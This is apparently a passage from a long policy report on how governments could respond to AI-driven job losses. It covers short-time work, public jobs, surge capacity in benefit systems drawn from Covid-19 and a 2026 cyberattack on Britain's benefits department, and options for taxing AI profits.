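Short-time work is effective when demand will recover. A car factory that keeps its welders through a bad year doesn't have to find and train new ones afterwards. If AI has permanently taken over a firm's bookkeeping, short-time work only postpones the bookkeepers' dismissal. Giulia Giupponi and Camille Landais studied the Italian scheme during the long slump after 2008 and found that it saved jobs at first but also slowed workers' move from unproductive firms to better ones. When AI takes over employees' work, a government could offer short-time work for six months, on condition that the firm retrains them for posts it has identified.

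Anthropic suggests tax credits for firms that adopt AI and move their staff into substantially different roles. The credits can preserve jobs during a shock, but they attract fraud and reward firms for what they would have done anyway. If a firm would have dismissed 10 of its 100 affected workers but keeps them all because of a credit of $5,000 per worker, the credit costs $500,000, or $50,000 for each job saved.

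#### Public jobs

Edwards asks whether unemployed people could choose public employment instead of benefits, perhaps through an enlarged AmeriCorps, the American national service programme. South Korea already had about 840,000 people over 60 in public jobs through its senior employment programme in 2021.

The evidence for public jobs depends on their purpose. The worldwide review by Card and colleagues found that temporary public jobs did little to help people into ordinary employment, and sometimes made it less likely. But if ordinary jobs are scarce, the public job is itself the benefit. In 2020 the Austrian town of Gramatneusiedl began offering a job to every resident who had been unemployed for a year, with no obligation to accept. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner found that long-term unemployment in the town fell sharply and that participants had higher incomes and felt more secure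 and more included. This shows that the idea can work in one small town, but it doesn't show that a ministry could find useful tasks for a million people.

A million public jobs at $40,000 each, with another $10,000 per job for supervision and equipment, would cost $50 billion a year. Paying the same people $1,000 a month would cost $12 billion. The jobs justify the extra $38 billion only if the work is worth at least that much, so a government should begin with services that are already short of staff and hard to automate, such as care for old people. Office work would be a poor choice, since AI might soon do that too.

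#### Shorter hours

If AI cut the amount of human work by a tenth, employers could in principle keep everybody by reducing the week from 40 hours to 36. But at the same hourly wage, workers would lose a tenth of their income, and keeping their weekly wage the same would raise the employer's hourly cost by 11 per cent and make AI even cheaper by comparison. Hunt found that when German unions negotiated shorter hours in the 1980s and 1990s, hourly pay rose roughly enough to keep monthly earnings the same, which gave employers little reason to hire.

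Trials of a four-day week do not show whether shorter hours would prevent unemployment. About 2,900 people at 61 British organisations took part in one in 2022, and most of the organisations kept the arrangement. But the organisations had volunteered, and they aimed to get the same work done in less time. An organisation that achieves this has happier staff but no need to hire more people. Shorter hours are probably a better way to share the gains from AI than to prevent unemployment.

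### Slowing or steering automation

Slower automation lets more of the job cuts happen through retirement. In the occupation of 100,000 people described at the start, employers dismiss 37,500 workers if half the jobs go in five years, and 25,000 if they go in ten. Taking ten years instead of five would therefore prevent 12,500 dismissals, but it would also delay the automation of 50,000 jobs by an average of two and a half years. If automating a job saves £10,000 a year, the delay would cost £1.25 billion, or £100,000 for each dismissal prevented.

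The £100,000 it would take to prevent one dismissal could instead pay a worker on £30,000 full wages for more than three years. On these numbers, it would be better to let automation go ahead and compensate people. If automation saved only £3,000 per job, as it might when the AI costs nearly as much as the clerk, preventing a dismissal would cost £30,000 and slowing automation would look much more attractive. The comparison also assumes that the government can identify the people who lose out, pay them promptly and raise the money. Anthropic makes the same point, citing economic theory that slowing a technology is easier to justify when the tools for redistributing its gains are poor.

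Anthropic would support rules that manage the pace of displacement if unemployment reached around 10 per cent, as long as they applied to every firm, because a firm that slowed automation alone would lose customers to its competitors. Countries face the same problem to some extent, since a country that slowed automation in its call centres could lose that work to one that didn't. The risk is much lower for services such as hospital care, which can't easily move abroad. A 10 per cent trigger would work only if the rules were ready beforehand.

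Existing legal limits on automation are much narrower. Brookings describes state laws that require human judgement in sensitive decisions, such as whether a health insurer will pay for treatment, and a 2025 Illinois law against using AI in place of mental health professionals. Legislators passed many of these laws mainly to protect the public. The laws can do that well, but they preserve few jobs, and a ban like Illinois's is worse for people who would rather use an AI therapist now than wait months for a human one. States should review such bans regularly, because the case for them weakens if AI becomes safer than the care people can actually get.

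Governments can try to steer how employers use AI while keeping its benefits. The Hamilton Project's *Building pro-worker AI* (2026) defines pro-worker technology as technology that makes human skills and expertise more valuable. Governments could favour such technology when buying products and funding research, but officials would find it hard to tell which products qualify. An AI tool that lets a junior technician repair a hospital scanner makes the technician's time more valuable and the specialist's less so, and a later version might replace both. Governments have most control over their own workplaces, where they can decide before buying an AI tool whether to use the time it saves to shorten queues or cut staff.

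## Making benefit systems able to handle a sudden surge

Even a well-designed benefit can leave many displaced workers without money if a million people claim it in a month and the office can process only a fifth of the claims. Surge capacity is a public service's ability to cope when demand suddenly rises to several times its normal level. Covid-19 was the best recent test of it, because within weeks lockdowns stopped millions of people from working.

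### How a short surge leaves a long backlog

Suppose a benefits office can process 50,000 claims a week and normally receives 45,000. A wave of layoffs then brings in 150,000 a week for eight weeks. The backlog grows by 100,000 a week and reaches 800,000. When claims return to normal, the office has spare capacity of only 5,000 a week, so it takes 160 weeks, or about three years, to clear the backlog. The general formula is:

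weeks to clear = (*a* − *c*) × *w* / (*c* − *n*)

Here *a* is the number of claims a week during the surge, *c* the office's weekly capacity, *w* the length of the surge in weeks and *n* the normal number of claims a week.

Nobody would wait three years if the office took claims in order. Someone who claimed at the end of the eighth week would have 800,000 claims ahead of theirs and wait 16 weeks. But someone who lost their job a year and a half later, long after the layoffs had ended, would still wait eight weeks.

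| Capacity | Backlog after eight weeks | Weeks to clear it | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 a week throughout | 800,000 | 160 | 16 weeks |
| 55,000 a week throughout | 760,000 | 76 | 14 weeks |
| Doubles to 100,000 from week seven | 700,000 | 13 | 7 weeks |
| Doubles to 100,000 from week three | 500,000 | 9 | 5 weeks |

A permanent 10 per cent increase in capacity halves the time needed to clear the backlog but hardly shortens the longest wait. Doubling capacity until the backlog is gone works far better, even if it starts late. A department should therefore put most of its effort into preparing to expand quickly.

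### What happened during Covid-19

Each American state runs its own unemployment insurance, and many use very old computer systems. New claims nationwide rose from about 280,000 a week in mid-March 2020 to more than 6 million by the end of the month. Congress created several new programmes at the same time, including one for self-employed people. The Labor Department's inspector general later found that states took an average of 38 days to make their first payments under that programme.

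Many state systems could not easily calculate a percentage of each worker's old wage, so Congress added a flat $600 a week to everybody's benefit. The economists Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra estimated that, with this supplement, more than two-thirds of eligible workers could get more in benefits than they had earned.

Congress also let self-employed applicants certify their own eligibility at first, without proof of earnings. The Government Accountability Office's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023) estimates that fraud in all the unemployment programmes came to between $100 billion and $135 billion from April 2020 to May 2023, or 11 to 15 per cent of the benefits paid. According to Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023), the Labor Department replied that the office's model "likely overestimates the level of fraud", but did not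 dispute that fraud was rampant early in the pandemic.

A single national department runs Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit. The National Audit Office's *Universal Credit* (2020) reports that 2.9 million people were on it in February 2020, and that 90 per cent of new claimants that month got their first payment in full and on time, after a minimum wait of five weeks. Thérèse Coffey told Parliament in *DWP's response to coronavirus (COVID-19)* that the department had received over 1.8 million claims between 16 March and the end of April, or more than 270,000 a week. Online queues reached tens of thousands of people, and Computer Weekly reported that the government's identity-checking service was a particular bottleneck.

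To keep up, the Department for Work and Pensions relaxed some checks and moved 6,000 of its 8,000 compliance staff to other work, according to Civil Service World's *NAO sounds alarm over DWP’s ‘record high’ fraud and error rates*. The National Audit Office's *Department for Work and Pensions accounts 2020-21* credits the department with getting support to people in need promptly. But overpayments rose from 9.4 per cent of Universal Credit spending to 14.5 per cent, or £5.5 billion. The department attributes £3.8 billion of this to the surge and the relaxed checks. That figure overstates the cost of paying claims quickly, because some of the extra claims would have contained errors in any year. At the previous year's rate, the department would have overpaid about £3.6 billion on the same spending, so the higher rate added roughly £1.9 billion.

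Britain's furlough scheme, formally the Coronavirus Job Retention Scheme, paid employers 80 per cent of the wages of staff they kept on but had no work for, up to £2,500 a month each. The government announced it on 20 March 2020 and opened it on 20 April. By 30 April, the tax authority had paid 99.8 per cent of the claims employers made in the first four days. The National Audit Office's *Implementing employment support schemes in response to the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) notes that the computer system took four weeks to build, while the authority's major projects normally take at least 18 months.

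| Scheme | Size of the surge | Speed | Estimated losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| US unemployment insurance | New claims rose more than twentyfold in two weeks | First payments after 38 days on average in the programme for the self-employed | 11–15% (fraud only) |
| Universal Credit | Claimants doubled from 3 million to 6 million | Minimum wait of five weeks, with loans available sooner | 14.5% in 2020–21 (error and fraud) |
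| UK furlough | 11.7 million jobs over the life of the scheme | Opened after 31 days, with nearly all early claims paid by day 41 | 4.6%, including the scheme for the self-employed (error and fraud) |

If GAO's estimate is right, the gap between the American and British losses is larger than the table shows, because the American percentage leaves out innocent mistakes. The furlough figure, about £4.5 billion across the two schemes, may be too low. It comes from the National Audit Office's *Delivery of employment support schemes in response to the Covid-19 pandemic* (2022), which gives a range of £3.2 billion to £6.3 billion and criticises the evidence behind it. The largest item, £2.3 billion, is for people who worked while their employers claimed they were on furlough. The tax authority estimated this partly from surveys that covered only the first few months.

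### Why furlough was faster

The tax authority already had payroll records for every employer that could claim. It limited the scheme to existing taxpayers, which kept out people who had just made up a business. Employers also did much of the work, since each claimed for about nine jobs on average and passed the money on through its own payroll. Universal Credit staff, by contrast, had to establish each household's income, savings, rent and living arrangements.

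Simple rules made this speed possible. The officials who designed the policy worked with those who would run it, and they agreed to keep the calculation simple and use data that was easy to obtain. The Department for Work and Pensions could not simplify Universal Credit as much, but it could redeploy thousands of staff.

Relying on existing records also left people out. Up to 2.9 million were ineligible for the furlough and self-employment schemes, including the newly self-employed and company directors who paid themselves in dividends. Simple rules sent money to people who did not need it. About £3.5 billion of the first three grants to the self-employed went to people whose turnover had risen. In July 2021 the government began asking claimants to declare how far their turnover had fallen, which saved up to £2.5 billion.

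A government could not simply reuse furlough for workers displaced by AI, because a dismissed worker has no employer to claim for them. But a tax authority whose payroll records show a worker's last wage and leaving date could still calculate an emergency payment without asking the worker for either. Graduates who have never had a job would need a different process, such as a short claim that officials check against university records.

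Most of the 20 countries that the National Audit Office asked about similar schemes were faster than Britain, and almost all of the faster countries had an existing scheme to adapt. This is good evidence for setting up emergency payment schemes in advance.

### The attack on Britain's benefits department

The Department for Work and Pensions detected the cyberattack on the night of Thursday 26 November and took many of its online services offline as a precaution. Citizens Advice's *If you've been affected by the DWP cyber attack* lists Universal Credit, the state pension, jobseeker's allowance and the main disability and carers' benefits among those affected. According to Inquisitr's *DWP confirms cyber attack as Universal Credit portal stays down* (2026), 8.4 million Universal Credit claimants could not reach their online accounts.

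The department said it would continue making regular payments, about 2.5 million a day. Some claimants still reported missed or late payments, and 600 civil servants moved to the phone lines, according to Bureau of AI's *UK DWP hack that locked benefits claimants out of online services* (2026). Self-employed claimants, who have to report their earnings every month, did so at a jobcentre or by phone, a minister said in UK Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). The department promised not to penalise people for anything the attack had prevented them from doing. Universal Credit accounts were back online by 3 December, though Peters (2026), in *Universal Credit is back online, but the DWP warns of more disruption*, reported that access might be intermittent at first.

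Burnham told the House of Commons Liaison Committee that there was no evidence so far that anyone had taken personal data. He ordered an urgent investigation into the cause and a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. He also asked the benefits department for an expert-led review of the lessons. The government has called the attack AI-enabled, but Martin (2026) points out in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* that it has not said what the AI did or whether people were directing it.

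Paying existing claimants requires little more than a list of names, amounts and bank accounts. Accepting a new claimant requires an application form, an identity check and access to several sets of records, and the attack interrupted the online form. In the example above, a week without the form would delay up to 45,000 new claims in normal times and 150,000 during the surge, so an attacker who wanted to do the most damage would strike during the surge.

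Telephones are a limited substitute. The department answered about 43 million calls in 2024–25, or 86 per cent of those it received, according to Westminster Brief's *Departmental Response Times* (2026). That is about 830,000 a week. If one in ten Universal Credit claimants called once during a week-long outage, the number of calls would double. The 600 extra staff could answer perhaps 120,000 of the additional calls, at 40 a day each.

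An outage can also last much longer than a week. In April 2025 the Legal Aid Agency discovered an attack on the online services it uses to pay lawyers in England and Wales, a minister told MPs (Parallel Parliament, *Legal Aid Agency*, 2025). The agency took some of those services offline for months.

### Preparing for a surge and an outage together

Engineers should load-test the whole claims process by sending simulated claims through it at three, five and ten times the normal rate until something fails. The test must include services run by other organisations, because one of these, an identity check, slowed Universal Credit claims in 2020. After each repair, engineers should repeat the test to find the next weak point.

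**Rules written in advance.** Officials should decide before a crisis which checks they would suspend, who can suspend them and when they would resume. They also need legal powers to recover overpayments. Britain's tax authority opened the furlough scheme without these powers and received them only in July 2020. Dynan and colleagues expect faster job losses to increase public pressure on governments to respond. Ministers are then likely to announce payments that their computer systems cannot calculate. If engineers had already tested a few payment designs, ministers could choose one of those instead.

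**Staff reserves.** The tax authority estimated that recruiting and training people for complex compliance work would take up to 18 months, so reserves have to come mostly from staff who have already practised the work. Drawing too many of them from one place is dangerous. In 2020 the benefits department moved three-quarters of its compliance staff to other work, which sped up payments but left few people to catch false claims just as criminals were making them in other people's names. Drawing reserves from policy teams or other departments would have done less harm.

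**Offline fallbacks.** The department should keep a recent copy of its payment list on a separate system that an attacker cannot reach from the main network, and agree with its banks how to pay from it. For new claims, staff need a one-page form they can fill in by hand or over the phone, and the authority to make a small emergency payment based on it. They should also be able to backdate claims. In November, people could ask for most benefits to be backdated to the day they first tried to claim, but not the main disability benefits, for which they had to get through by phone.

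A month-long surge test with invented claimants would be more useful if it included an outage, such as a ten-day loss of the online service announced in the third week. The organisers should also include some fraudulent claims to measure how many are approved. Banks, call-centre contractors and the identity service need to take part, and a named official should have a deadline to fix each fault.

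Preparations decay when governments stop paying attention to them. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) had made 26 recommendations on unemployment insurance since 2018, and 16 were still not fully in place in September 2023. By then Congress had cut hundreds of millions of dollars in help for the states, and GAO said the cut had hurt efforts to prevent fraud, according to Route Fifty's *Pandemic unemployment insurance fraud could have cost $135B, says government watchdog* (2023).

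### How much fraud to accept for speed

Governments that pay first and check later recover little of the money they wrongly pay out. American states had recovered $1.2 billion in fraudulent payments by May 2023, about 1 per cent of the fraud GAO estimated. Britain's tax authority expected to recover around £1.1 billion from its two schemes, about a quarter of its central estimate of error and fraud. Checks before payment are therefore worth much more than the same checks afterwards, provided they are quick.

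Suppose 800,000 people are waiting for a first payment of £800, and a tenth of the claims are false. Paying everyone at once would lose £64 million. Checking every claim fully would avoid most of that loss, but 720,000 honest people would have to wait, some for 16 weeks. The office could instead pay £400 immediately to everyone who passed a quick check of identity and bank account. If that stopped half the false claims, the loss would fall to £16 million, and honest claimants would have something to live on while staff finished checking their claims.

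The quick check should look for organised fraud, for example by finding one bank account behind fifty claims. Checks on savings, housing costs, living arrangements and self-employed earnings take longer, so they can wait a few weeks, but no one should put them off indefinitely, because the Department for Work and Pensions names these four as the largest causes of error and fraud in Universal Credit. Late checks also hurt honest claimants, who may have spent an overpayment before they learn that they have to repay it.

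### Where AI could help process claims

The Covid-19 cases predate modern AI, so they show where claims pile up but not how well AI would clear them. AI could match claims to payroll records, read tenancy agreements, spot groups of suspiciously similar claims and tell callers when their money will arrive. Officials should still make any decision to refuse a payment.

Suppose AI could complete the easiest half of the claims in the example of the overloaded office. Staff would receive 75,000 a week during the surge. If they still completed 50,000 a week, the backlog would peak at 200,000 and take about seven weeks to clear afterwards. But the remaining claims would be the hard ones, and if each took three times as long as an easy one, staff would complete only about 33,000 a week. The backlog would then reach 333,000 and take 31 weeks to clear. That is still far less than the 160 weeks it would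 take without AI, but a plan based on the average claim would underestimate the time by about 24 weeks.

Criminals can also use AI to forge thousands of payslips and tenancy agreements. An office that checks claims against records from employers, landlords and banks will be harder to fool than one that relies on documents claimants upload. Offices should rehearse handling a surge with their AI switched off, since a supplier's outage could otherwise halve their capacity during a real surge.

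## Protecting tax revenue and sharing the gains from AI

Even a government that can process a million new benefit claims on time needs the money to pay them, and its tax revenue may fall if AI moves income from heavily taxed wages to more lightly taxed profits.

### Why a smaller share for workers costs revenue

Britain's independent budget forecaster worked through an extreme case in July. In the Office for Budget Responsibility's *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026), wages and salaries fall from 40 per cent of GDP in 2030–31 to 20 per cent in 2075–76, and profits rise to fill the gap. The effective tax rate, meaning tax actually paid divided by the income, averages 46 per cent on wages and 27 per cent on profits. Every pound that moves from wages to profits therefore costs the government 19p:

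revenue lost = *s* × (*t*₁ − *t*₂)

Here *s* is the share of GDP that moves, *t*₁ the effective tax rate on wages and *t*₂ the rate on profits. With these numbers, the loss is 20 × (0.46 − 0.27) = 3.8 per cent of GDP. In an economy of £3.6 trillion, roughly Britain's forecast size for 2030–31, that would be about £138 billion a year.

Replacing the lost revenue would take large tax rises. VAT, Britain's main consumption tax, is expected to raise about 7.5 per cent of GDP by 2075–76, so its standard rate would have to rise from 20 to about 30 per cent, even if people bought just as much. If profits rose from 16 to 36 per cent of GDP, taxing all of them at an effective rate of about 38 per cent would also close the gap, provided companies did not move their profits elsewhere.

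The Office for Budget Responsibility calls the case highly stylised and puts it at the upper end of the published estimates. Its main projection assumes no shift, because the British labour share has stayed at around 55 per cent of GDP since the mid-1980s. That figure uses a wider measure, which includes employers' contributions and self-employment. The share changed little when computers and the internet arrived. AI that replaces workers would lower the share, new kinds of work would raise it, and AI that makes workers more productive could do either, because it raises both wages and profits. The office estimates that over ten years AI could replace the work of about 10 per cent of the labour force and assist another 30 per cent.

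The loss from a given shift could also be smaller than 3.8 per cent if the remaining wages went mostly to high earners, who pay higher tax rates, or larger if the new profits escaped existing taxes.

### Four American scenarios

Dynan and colleagues, who include the former budget director Douglas Elmendorf, are more optimistic about the United States. They add faster growth from AI to official projections in which federal debt rises from 101 per cent of GDP in 2026 to 175 per cent in 30 years, and they assume no change in tax or spending law.

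| Scenario | GDP after 30 years, compared with the projection | Debt, compared with the projection | Resulting debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Everyone's income rises in proportion | 16% higher | 39 points lower | 136% of GDP |
| 2. Only the richest fifth gain | 16% higher | 49 points lower | 126% |
| 3. As in 2, with 2% fewer people in work | 16% higher | 49 points lower | 126% |
| 4. Faster growth, 6% fewer people in work, and only capital owners in the richest fifth gain | 35% higher | 49 points lower | 126% |
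| Variant of 4, in which the richest fifth gain through wages as well | 35% higher | 94 points lower | 81% |

Debt ends up below today's level only in the variant. Even there, the extra wages still go only to the richest fifth, so the result should not reassure most workers.

Greater inequality helps the budget in the second scenario because the richest fifth pay an average of 25.9 per cent of their income in federal tax, compared with 20.6 per cent for all households. The fourth scenario has twice the extra productivity growth of the second but no greater fall in debt, because the gains are in capital income, which is lightly taxed. Dynan and colleagues use a tax rate of 15 per cent for capital income. They estimate a rate of about 10 per cent on new investment that only just covers its cost, and 28 per cent on existing assets and exceptional profits, which combines the 21 per cent corporate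 tax with an effective capital gains tax of 9 per cent. They assume half of capital income is of each kind, which gives an average of 19 per cent, and lower that to 15 per cent to allow for evasion.

### Why the two studies point in different directions

The British illustration holds GDP fixed and changes only who receives it. In the American scenarios, the economy is larger and public spending grows more slowly than GDP. That slower spending growth accounts for 30 points of the 39-point improvement in the first scenario. Another 7 come from the effect of growth and interest rates on existing debt, and only 2 from higher revenue relative to GDP.

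This lag comes partly from law and partly from the forecasters' method. American Social Security pensions rise with prices once a person has retired, so a boom in wages or profits does not raise them. Fewer people qualify for health cover for the poor when incomes rise. The forecasters also assume that many departments' budgets will grow only with inflation for ten years.

Dynan and colleagues doubt that governments would let this happen, and say the improvement may be "at least partly illusory". American revenue has shown no trend relative to GDP for six decades, and neither has most spending outside pensions and health. If spending kept up with the economy, the first scenario would lower debt by only about 9 points instead of 39. Their third scenario also leaves out the extra benefits that unemployed people would claim. However, they assume that faster growth would push up interest rates.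 Without that rise, debt in the first scenario would be another 12 points lower.

Adding growth to the British case makes the two studies easier to compare. Tax would fall from 38 to about 34 per cent of GDP, so an economy 11 per cent larger would raise the same amount in pounds. Over 45 years, that requires about 0.23 percentage points of extra growth a year, close to the 0.2 points that the Office for Budget Responsibility expects AI to add over the next decade. Revenue would then cover public services if they cost no more than they would have without AI, but not if their cost grew with the economy.

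Spending on teachers and nurses might well lag behind GDP if AI held wages down, because the state would not have to match rising pay elsewhere. But far more people would then need income support, so I would not expect total spending to lag nearly as much as in the American projections.

### What higher unemployment would cost by 2030

Finance ministers also have to worry about the next five years. The Office for Budget Responsibility's March 2026 *Economic and fiscal outlook* tests what happens if unemployment settles at 5.5 per cent instead of 4.1 per cent.

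| Cause of the higher unemployment | GDP | Extra borrowing per year | Of which lost revenue | Extra debt by 2030–31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology replaces workers | Unchanged | £9 billion | £6 billion | 1.3% of GDP |
| Workers cost employers more | 1.4% lower | £15 billion | £11 billion | 3.5% of GDP |

Job losses caused by technology damage public finances less than those caused by labour costs, because the remaining workers produce more and companies pay tax on the extra profit. Even so, two-thirds of the cost to the government is lost revenue, so a ministry that budgeted only for unemployment benefits would miss most of it.

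If the cost rose in proportion, 10 per cent unemployment would add about £38 billion a year to borrowing. This estimate is rough at best, because the March scenario covers a rise of only 1.4 percentage points under ordinary benefit rules.

Britain has little room for even the smaller sum, £9 billion. The October edition of the Office for Budget Responsibility's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) forecasts that the government will meet its main budget rule for 2029–30 with £15 billion to spare, and the £9 billion would use up more than half of that. Productivity matters more than either figure. Borrowing could be about £50 billion lower by 2030–31 if productivity grew half a percentage point a year faster than forecast, and about £40 billion higher if it grew half a point slower. By raising productivity, AI could improve the budget while it displaces workers, but a ministry can't count on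 the growth arriving before the job losses.

### Korinek and Lockwood's two stages of reform

If wages shrink permanently, governments will need to tax something else. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) expect this shift in taxation to happen in two stages.

In the first, machines do most of the work but people still consume most of what the economy produces. Wage taxes raise less and less, and consumption taxes become the main source of revenue. An AI company's owner who never pays income tax on its rising value still pays consumption tax when buying furniture. A constant consumption tax also doesn't discourage saving because, unlike a yearly tax on investment returns, it doesn't make spending later more expensive than spending now.

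A consumption tax at rate *c* has the same effect as a tax on wages of *c* / (1 + *c*) plus a one-off levy at the same rate on all existing wealth. A consumption tax of 25 per cent is therefore equivalent to a wage tax and a wealth levy of 20 per cent each. Someone with £125,000 in savings could buy only £100,000 of goods, as if the government had taken a fifth of the money. The tax therefore reaches people who already own AI shares. It also reaches pensioners who paid income tax years ago on the money they saved, and they would have good reason to complain.

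Displaced workers would also pay a consumption tax, so Korinek and Lockwood combine it with an equal payment to everyone. With a 25 per cent tax and a £4,000 payment, a person who buys £10,000 of goods pays £2,500 in tax and ends up £1,500 better off, while a person who buys £400,000 of goods pays £100,000 and ends up £96,000 worse off. A finance ministry that kept the tax but dropped the payment would make poverty worse.

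The first stage can raise revenue too late. An owner who reinvests every dollar for fifteen years pays no consumption tax in those years, when the government may most need money for displaced workers. Korinek and Lockwood accept that ordinary taxes on investment returns could supplement consumption taxes where evasion or administrative problems limit them and inequality is high.

They would also tax economic rents, which are returns above the minimum investors need to go ahead with a project. If a company would build a data centre for a return of 8 per cent and earns 20 per cent, a tax on the extra 12 percentage points does not change its decision. Land, radio spectrum, satellite orbits, unique datasets and monopoly profits can all produce rents. Rents are difficult to recognise, however. An investor might put £100 million into each of ten AI ventures, lose everything on nine and get £1.1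 billion from the tenth. The tenth looks extremely profitable, but the investor has made only 10 per cent overall, and a heavy tax on that one success would discourage investment in all ten.

The second stage is much more speculative. AI systems, or a handful of owners who already have all they want, would reinvest nearly everything, so a consumption tax would miss most of the output. Governments would have to tax AI capital directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a growing tree, because taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax on that capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly about 4 per cent.

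This tax is heavier than it sounds because it falls on the capital as well as the profit. If AI capital worth £100 billion grew to £120 billion in a year, the government would take £4.8 billion, or 24 per cent of the gain, and the capital would still grow by about 15 per cent. When Korinek and Lockwood assume that people care more about having a steady income, the best rate rises to about 11 per cent. The model leaves out tax avoidance and competition between countries, so it is more useful for choosing the direction of reform than for setting the rate.

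### Taxes on capital, automation and computing

| Measure | What it taxes or owns | How people could avoid it | Effect on investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher taxes on profits and capital gains | Income from all kinds of capital | Moving profits abroad, or never selling | Discourages some, unless it falls only on rents |
| Wealth tax | The value of what rich people own | Moving away, or undervaluing private companies | Discourages saving |
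| Consumption tax | What people buy | Undeclared sales, or spending abroad | Little |
| Robot or computing tax | Machines and data centres | Putting the machines in another country | Discourages it directly |
| Tax on AI services sold to consumers | Subscriptions and AI output | Using a foreign supplier or a free model | Little, if businesses are exempt |
| Public wealth fund | Company shares | Hard to avoid once the state owns the shares | Little, if the state pays market prices |
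| Individual equity accounts | Shares in each citizen's name | Hard to avoid, but people may sell early | Little, on the same condition |

The simplest way to collect more from AI profits is to repair existing taxes. As the figures above show, the United States taxes a marginal investment in new equipment at only about 6 per cent. Investors pay capital gains tax only when they sell, and if they die first, their heirs never pay it on the earlier gains. Dynan and colleagues cite the law professor Zachary Liscow, who would end this exemption for heirs and return the top income tax and corporate tax rates to earlier levels. None of these changes requires officials to decide which companies count as AI companies.

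A wealth tax reaches gains on assets that owners never sell. Dynan and colleagues cite an estimate that California's billionaires paid income tax worth about 0.2 per cent of their wealth a year between 2023 and 2025. The economists who made that estimate expect a permanent state wealth tax to raise substantial revenue even after some billionaires leave. But the tax authority would have to value private companies every year, and it is unclear whether the US constitution allows a federal wealth tax.

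Korinek and Lockwood would mostly save taxes on robots and computing for the second stage. These taxes are appealing because they fall on the machines that replace workers, but they make useful investment more expensive while people still depend on it. A charge on every use of AI would have a similar fault. If a hospital, its software supplier and the supplier's cloud company each paid 10 per cent on the AI they used, patients would bear the tax three times. VAT avoids this by refunding businesses and charging only the final customer, so Korinek and Lockwood would use VAT to tax AI services.

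A separate tax on digital services would also have to grow many times over to replace taxes on work. Britain already has one, and the Office for Budget Responsibility forecast in March that it would raise £1.5 billion in 2030–31, compared with £677 billion from income tax and National Insurance. Filling the £138 billion gap would take more than 90 times the digital services tax's forecast revenue.

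The better argument for a robot tax is that it could change what companies invent. Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz argue that it can push companies towards tools that help workers, which is worthwhile when redistributing money afterwards is costly. This works only while human labour is still valuable. Taxing labour less could have some of the same effect. Abolishing American payroll taxes would cut the cost of employing someone by roughly 15 per cent, though it would remove a large source of revenue and weaken the idea that workers have earned their pensions.

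### Owning shares instead of taxing profits

A government that taxes profits at 25 per cent already receives a quarter of what companies report. Owning shares also gives it a claim on profits that companies find harder to avoid. If a company earns £100 million and reports all of it, the government collects £25 million, and a public fund with a tenth of the shares has a claim on £7.5 million of what remains. If the company moves £60 million to a country with no corporate tax, the tax falls to £10 million but the fund's claim rises to £9 million, because avoiding tax leaves more for shareholders, including the public. Dynan and colleagues add that a later government could cut a tax more easily than it could give away shares.

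A fund that paid out 4 per cent of its value a year would have to be worth 95 per cent of GDP to replace the 3.8 per cent of GDP that Britain loses in the extreme case. Such a fund would be about as large as Britain's public debt.

A government can borrow to buy shares for a fund, but Britain has recently paid between 4.5 and 5.5 per cent on ten-year debt, so the shares would have to earn more than that before the public gained anything. The fund would also tend to lose money when the public finances were already under strain. The Office for Budget Responsibility estimated that a 35 per cent fall in share prices could add £26 billion to a single year's borrowing, mostly for reasons unrelated to a fund. If Britain owned £100 billion of shares, the same fall would also cause a £35 billion loss on paper. Buying the shares with tax revenue is less risky but leaves the government with less to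 spend now.

Another proposal is for AI companies to pay a one-off tax in new shares. Companies would not need cash to pay it and could not avoid it by moving profits abroad. Officials would still have to define an AI company, which is hard when banks and supermarkets build their own models. Investors might also fear that the tax would be repeated, and invest less.

Korinek and Lockwood value public investment funds as insurance, because shares pay little if AI disappoints and a lot if it transforms the economy. They are right, but share prices already reflect what investors expect, so a fund that buys at market prices makes an unusual gain only if AI turns out more profitable than the market thought. A fund that bought only listed companies would also miss early gains, since much AI wealth builds up in private ones. Private firms hold 19 per cent of American corporate capital, up from 8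 per cent in 2000, according to figures that Dynan and colleagues quote. Buying into private firms early would bring some conspicuous losses, and politicians would be tempted to steer the money towards favoured companies. A passive fund with published rules would be safer, though later governments could loosen the rules.

Individual accounts give each citizen the shares directly. At one extreme, people would hold a claim on a public fund that they could not sell or borrow against and that would become a pension in old age. This protects them from their own bad decisions but may feel like just another government promise. At the other extreme, everyone would receive shares in an index fund at 18 and could cash them in. This gives people real ownership, but some would sell within a year.

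Accounts that hold shares can spread wealth over decades, but they can't replace the income support people need in the month they lose a job. Giving 270 million American adults $1,000 of shares each would cost $270 billion and pay each person about $40 a year. Paying them $1,000 a month would take $300,000 of shares each, or $81 trillion in total, around two and a half times annual national income.

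AI companies could also promise in advance to share exceptional profits, an arrangement called a windfall clause. The promise costs the public nothing, but a finance ministry should not budget for the revenue until the promise is legally binding.

### When the profits go abroad

Most countries have no leading AI company, and the British and American studies barely cover these countries. They can lose tax revenue when businesses replace workers with foreign AI services. If a British retailer replaced office staff costing £50 million with a £20 million service from an American AI company, its profit would rise by £30 million. At the effective rates above, the state would lose the £23 million it collected from the wages and gain about £8 million from the extra profit. It would collect little or nothing from the £20 million that goes to America. If a British supplier earned that £20 million as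 profit, Britain would collect another £5.4 million.

A country that sells office work to foreigners would be in a worse position. When an overseas bank closes a call centre there and uses AI instead, the wages disappear and the saving appears in the bank's accounts in its home country, so the country that lost the jobs has no extra profit to tax.

Consumption taxes only partly solve this. A government can charge VAT on an AI subscription that a resident buys from abroad, because the tax depends on where the customer lives. But if the owners of AI companies live and spend in California, their spending adds nothing to VAT revenue in the UK or the Philippines, where people who have lost their wages also buy less. The first stage of Korinek and Lockwood's plan therefore works better for countries where the owners live than for countries that import AI.

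Countries that import AI could tax foreign suppliers' local sales, but this invites retaliation. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Taxes on land and other things that cannot move are safer, though they reach AI profits only indirectly.

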